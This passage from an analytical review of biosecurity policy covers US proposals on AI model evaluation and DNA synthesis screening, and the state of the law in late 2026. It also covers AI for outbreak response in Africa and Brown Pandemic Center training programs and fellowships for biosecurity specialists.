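Cameron is also a non-resident senior adviser to the Global Health Policy Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, according to Brown University. In February 2026 CSIS published a broader plan by Friedrichs and three colleagues, *American Biodefense: Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. It covers AI more briefly and asks less of developers. The plan would require the White House science office to work with leading AI laboratories on safety practices, including ways to monitor compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. It would use tax incentives and government purchasing to encourage companies to take part. It does not propose mandatory tests before a model's release.

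The CSIS plan is firmer on DNA screening, but it puts the duty on buyers. Every institution subject to US laws, regulations or funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. This could be quicker to apply than function-based screening because many suppliers already check against lists, but it would keep the weakness of those lists until the technology improved. The two reports nearly agree on attribution. Friedrichs wants more money for investigators in the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the departments of defense and state, as well as the return of an intelligence unit on biological threats that the administration had closed.

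The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has concentrated on biological data and model evaluations. It lists among its work a 2024 preprint on giving priority to high-consequence capabilities in evaluations, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, from February 2026. The latter would sort data into five levels, from fully open to data that users can analyze only in a secure environment, with government review of the results. It would restrict only a small set of newly generated, high-risk data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues praise the scheme but go further by proposing a central federal office to set standards for biological data and manage access to it. They would also require AI developers to disclose what kinds of biological data they train on.

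The Atlantic Council added AI to its biodefense priorities in July 2026 and called for investment in model evaluation, safeguards and attribution. Such investment wins support more easily than regulation and would improve the tests a regulator needs, but it would not make a reluctant company use those tests.

### Objections and replies

The usual objection to regulation is that it will slow American companies while foreign rivals carry on. Meta and OpenAI opposed a strict AI safety bill that California considered in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes. The governor vetoed the bill. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that compliance costs money and that excessive rules can hurt competitiveness. But they argue that regulation gave the drug industry a trusted route to market, and that AI companies need trust too, since over 60% of Americans in recent surveys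 doubted that these companies would develop AI responsibly.

The 2026 deterrence report also cites Cameron's framework from May as a "trailblazing analysis" which found that security measures and innovation can reinforce each other. This description overstates the evidence for the framework's untested proposals, and Cameron is an author of both documents. The report's comparison with drugs is stronger, but a drug regulator judges a product for a stated use, and a general AI model has no fixed list of uses.

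Cost is a narrower complaint, and the proposed tax credits and subsidies partly address it. But the prevention chapter contains no cost estimates for the testing, screening or federal hosting, so readers cannot judge whether the incentives would be large enough.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. A US regulator can fine an American developer but has little power over a foreign one, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The report recommends setting mandatory standards for releasing biological models openly, aligning US rules with those of allies, and opening talks with China on reducing risk. It also advises skepticism about how well global guardrails will work. Its wider theory helps here because detection and treatment do not depend on every developer's cooperation.

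Few people seem to have responded to the report in print. Sherwood-Randall discusses its recommendations in Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, but this is hardly an independent review, since her interviewer appears to be Jack Goldsmith, the legal scholar who advised her team.

DNA screening had support before the report came out. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would direct the commerce secretary to regulate DNA synthesis and would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill, noting that many leading American firms already meet such standards. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argued that screening serves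 both industry and security interests. Franz also co-wrote an article on tracing engineered pathogens that is one of the main sources for Cameron's chapter.

### The law in December 2026

None of the federal bills to regulate advanced AI had become law by early December 2026, so no federal statute required developers to test models for biological risk. An executive order in June set up a process for developers to give the government access to models up to thirty days before release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that the process is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. The White House's proposed AI legislation, published in March, would override many state laws and contains no biological safeguards.

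The binding rules come from the states. California's 2025 law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size. New York's law, enacted in December 2025, also requires safeguards against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Belfer report recommends that Congress leave both laws in place unless it passes a federal standard that is at least as protective.

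Rules on DNA screening are weaker. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government grants to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 superseded it and called for a revision. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report this, yet elsewhere write as though the grant condition still applies. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would require all suppliers to screen, but it was still a proposal when they completed their research in July.

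The 2026 deterrence report describes the government's revised policy on high-risk laboratory research as unpublished, but the government issued it that same month. Congress would still have to pass the single statute the report recommends for both public and private laboratories.

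## AI risk in Africa and the training of biosecurity specialists

The laws and bills on AI models and DNA orders apply mainly to American companies and laboratories. Cameron and James also work with African institutions, and in Africa the first difficulty is often detecting an outbreak. In *Beyond infrastructure* (Daily Maverick, 2026), they and Oluwatosin Akande, a fellow at the center, cite the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. At least three weeks passed between the first deaths and laboratory confirmation. In that time the virus infected 246 people, killed 80 and reached Uganda's capital.

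### What AI could do for outbreak response

James had already argued, with a large group of co-authors, that AI could help detect outbreaks earlier. *Artificial intelligence for health security in Africa*, by Standley, Breugelmans and colleagues, builds on a panel discussion held in Addis Ababa in March 2024 and appeared in the journal *Epidemics* in November 2025. Nine of its eighteen authors worked for CEPI, including Standley and Hebbeler. The two at Brown were Sabrina Chwalek and James, who helped write the first draft.

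Africa had 180 public health emergencies in 2023, and 90% of them were infectious diseases. Software can search news reports and social media for symptoms that cluster in one place and time. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, already runs a similar system that uses public health data. After laboratories sequence samples, AI models can help judge how serious a pathogen is and where it probably came from. Standley and colleagues also expect AI to help design vaccines, choose trial sites and forecast how many doses a region will need.

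Their examples vary widely in strength. For vaccine manufacturing, they describe a European trial of a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a factory, and note that companies in Africa offer the technique for mining and water management. They found too few cases of AI in African vaccine trials to describe one. Their example for countering false health claims is software that the United Nations tested before Zambia's 2021 election. Detection has better support, but they cite Google Flu Trends as a warning. It predicted influenza from web searches, but overestimated some seasons and missed the 2009 pandemic, and Google abandoned it in 2015.

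*Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response* (Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger example from COVID-19. It describes models that combined health data with mobile phone locations in 20 African cities. The models showed that people's movements were the key to understanding new waves of infection, which helped officials decide where to use limited resources. James is also an author of this editorial, alongside Africa CDC staff.

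### Misuse, poor data and dependence

Standley and colleagues write more about AI failing in ordinary use than about weapons. A model trained on data from elsewhere can work badly in Africa. For example, the image collections used to train diagnostic software contain too few pictures of darker skin, so the software is worse at finding disease in darker-skinned patients. Outbreak models may also be less accurate in places that collect little data. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of research on health AI in sub-Saharan Africa, found the evidence concentrated in South Africa and Nigeria, with little from Central Africa.

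Infrastructure is a separate problem, because even a well-trained model needs electricity, cooling, skilled staff and a reliable connection. Fewer than 40% of Africans regularly use the internet, compared with almost 70% of people worldwide.

The paper discusses dependence on outsiders more briefly. African countries supply about 30% of the critical minerals used for AI processing, but foreign companies usually extract them. AI firms also hire Africans to label data for low pay. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) treats geopolitical dependence as one reason AI's risks are especially acute on the continent.

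Standley and colleagues accept that chatbots can lower knowledge barriers to deliberate misuse, but call it "debatable" whether real danger would follow. They are more concerned about biological design tools, and see a critical opportunity for safeguards when someone tries to make what a tool has designed, for instance through rules on buying equipment and materials. They also want anyone assessing the risk to count the benefits that would be lost through restrictions.

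Their judgment on chatbots is dated, because they last revised the paper in March 2025, before Hong, Zhang and their colleagues published their trials with novices. In May 2026 James and his co-authors were less cautious, writing in the Daily Maverick that AI was lowering the barriers to pathogen design and opening up capabilities once limited to state programs.

The remedies for these risks can conflict. Better models for Africa require more African data, and Standley and colleagues want countries to share it. Protecting against misuse means restricting some pathogen data to approved users, and newer and poorer institutions may find it harder to get approval. The Africa paper does not explain how to do both.

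That tension is probably the best argument for the paper's main political claim, that Africans should help lead in setting the rules. So far they have had little part in it. In March 2024 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, with CEPI and others, published principles for the responsible use of AI in biological design. Almost a year later, nobody based in Africa had signed them, although several people had registered as supporters. A workshop on AI and biology that RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025 brought together people from "advanced industrial economies", according to RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025).

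The African Union published a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It emphasizes risks that Africans identify, but gives little detail on health. Fewer than a quarter of African countries had a national AI strategy at about that time. Standley and colleagues suggest adding AI to governments' existing health security plans, making data protection laws compatible across borders and involving local communities, but they propose no specific African rule against misuse. Ndembi and colleagues set out nine steps for introducing AI into health care, from assessing needs to documenting experience, but these mostly concern whether a system works and treats patients fairly.

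### The Munich declaration and the Bulletin op-ed

In February 2025, a year after its Munich exercise on AI and pandemics, the center returned to the city to raise the question of who sets the rules. With CEPI, NTI and *Foreign Policy*, it brought together early-career specialists from the Global South and senior decision-makers. The early-career specialists issued a declaration. Several of them came through iGEM, an organization that trains young people in synthetic biology. One of these, the Philippine researcher Kirsten Angeles, said that "conversations alone don't stop pandemics", according to iGEM's *A Declaration for Equitable Biosecurity*.

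The Brown Pandemic Center's *CEPI, Brown, NTI Partner with Rising Leaders* (2025) lists the declaration's demands. The signatories want fellowships that bring Global South specialists into high-level decisions, regular sessions for these specialists at meetings such as the one in Munich, and more collaboration among themselves. They also want separate biosecurity funding at bodies such as CEPI, the WHO and the Pandemic Fund, and the resources and training that laboratories in the Global South need to meet international safety standards. Finally, they want protective measures built into emerging technologies from the outset.

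That final demand covers AI, although the list does not mention it. The organizers' announcement specifically calls for pilot tests of guardrails on AI-enabled tools and faster adoption of DNA synthesis screening. Participants also agreed that, now that AI is designing biological molecules, biosecurity should be an essential part of public and private investment in research.

CEPI, NTI and the center endorsed the declaration, as did the Pandemic Action Network, Sentinel Bio, the Asia Center for Health Security and a number of experts. Most of these organizations were already committed to the cause. Sentinel Bio paid for the first round of the center's fellowships, and CEPI and the Pandemic Action Network hosted fellows. The announcement lists no government among the endorsers. The declaration, which the center calls historic, had a precedent. IFBA's *Mobilizing Youth to Strengthen the Biological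 Weapons Convention* describes a Youth Declaration for Biosecurity that an earlier group of young scientists from the Global South announced at an event on the treaty banning biological weapons.

In May 2025, members of the Munich group published an op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They called for the world to change how it prepares for biological threats by giving local leaders more power and spreading expertise fairly across regions. The Brown Pandemic Center's summary of the op-ed does not mention AI.

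### The AIxBiosecurity workshops

The center could itself act on the demand for training, and it already ran a program for newcomers in the United States. Since fall 2023 it has worked with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps specialists in fields such as AI and biotechnology move into government. Horizon has placed five fellows at the center, including Chwalek and Akande. The two organizations jointly run a yearly workshop in Washington for people considering a career in biosecurity policy.

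At the second workshop, in October 2024, Hebbeler and Lynda Stuart of the Institute for Protein Design discussed AI's effect on the field. Participants practiced pitching policy proposals, played through an emergency scenario and got career advice. Afterwards, 76% said they were more likely to pursue biosecurity policy, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *2024 Game Changers Workshop for Biosecurity Policy Inspires Next Generation Experts* (2024).

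Texas A&M University's Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs joined as a host for the third workshop, on 24–26 October 2025. The Brown Pandemic Center's *2025 Horizon Game Changers Workshop for Biosecurity Policy* (2025) describes a similar program, with participants taking the role of policymakers. More than 50 people, including Brown students, attended and met more than two dozen experts. This time, 81% said they were more likely to pursue biosecurity policy, and 93% said they were more excited about contributing to it.

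These figures show that people liked the workshop, but they cannot show that it changed anyone's career. The participants had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, and many might have entered the field anyway. One participant in 2024 said the event "confirmed my interest". There was no comparison group. The question also measures intentions rather than jobs, and "more likely" could mean a very small change. The rise from 76% to 81% amounts to only two or three people in a group of 50.

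A better test would be to choose participants by lottery from a pool of suitable applicants and, a few years later, compare their jobs with those of the applicants who were not chosen. An effect on policy would be even harder to establish, because someone would have to trace a particular decision to a former participant and show that it would probably have been different without the workshop.

### The Carnegie-funded fellowship

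The African program requires more of its participants. It began with a workshop in Addis Ababa in September 2024, which Sentinel Bio funded. In March 2026 the center announced a three-year, $900,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (now the Andrew Carnegie Foundation). The grant pays for a yearly course on policies to reduce biological threats and year-long fellowships for some of the course's participants. The Brown Daily Herald's *Pandemic Center receives $900,000 grant for African biosecurity fellowship* (2026) describes the course as online and nine to ten weeks long.

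The 36 participants in the first course came from more than 15 countries and included lawyers, engineers and veterinarians as well as public health workers. On 10 September 2026 the center named seven fellows, more than the three to five a year it had planned in March. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) lists six host organizations: Africa CDC, CEPI, the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, Resilience Action Network International, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and the center.

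Adam Abdullahi, an infectious disease researcher at the Institute of Human Virology Nigeria, will work at IBBIS on DNA synthesis safeguards and relations with policymakers. JohnBaptist Galiwango, a biosafety officer for Uganda's national science council, will help Africa CDC with laboratory security and the risks of emerging technology. Valentin Disashi, who manages high-containment laboratories in Kinshasa, will work on African policy for CEPI.

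The Brown Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction in Africa* (2026) mentions AI-assisted biotechnology, along with mirror life, as a risk on which fellows should develop policy, and gives equal weight to compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The fellows are also due to write policy briefs, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Brown University*. Counting the briefs will be easy but won't show whether the program has achieved its stated aim of lasting policy in African institutions. It is too early to assess that because the first fellows are only just in place.

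### Expertise as protection and as a risk

The program assumes that the world is safer when more people in more countries understand biological threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Role of Equitable Participation and Resource Distribution in Mitigating Biological Risks* (2024), an entry in a competition for young specialists, starts from the premise that biological threats spread easily among all communities. Ernest Moniz, who heads NTI, similarly argued when he endorsed the Munich declaration that every country has a stake in preventing misuse, whatever its level of biotechnology, because the consequences will almost certainly cross borders.

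Recent events in Africa support a more practical argument for training biosecurity specialists. James, Cameron and Akande cite the armed groups that seized Sudan's national public health laboratory in 2023, and a ransomware attack in 2024 that disabled the information system of South Africa's national laboratory service for six weeks. Trained staff can decide what a laboratory stores and how it keeps working when its computers fail, though they can't stop an armed takeover. According to a policy brief among the Brown Pandemic Center's publications, African countries have procedures for natural outbreaks but fewer for accidental or deliberate releases.

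The opposing worry is that this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. Standley and colleagues themselves write that misused chatbots can broaden the pool of people with such expertise. The Atlantic Council observes that AI is shortening work that once took years of specialized training and costly laboratories. If the scarcity of these skills has helped protect the world, spreading them weakens that protection. More training in biology would also produce more people with expertise, who Chan and colleagues think may gain more from AI than beginners do.

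None of these works measures either effect, so the balance has to be judged from what a course teaches. The worry applies mostly to laboratory skills and to tools that design or build organisms. The center's course teaches policy, and its participants are largely professionals who already have technical training. Learning to write a biosafety rule or assess a research proposal would be of little help to an attacker, so the case for spreading expertise seems clearly stronger here. It is less clear for the technical fellowships in pathogen detection that other organizations run in Africa, because they teach methods that could also be misused, though a country needs people with those skills to confirm an Ebola outbreak.
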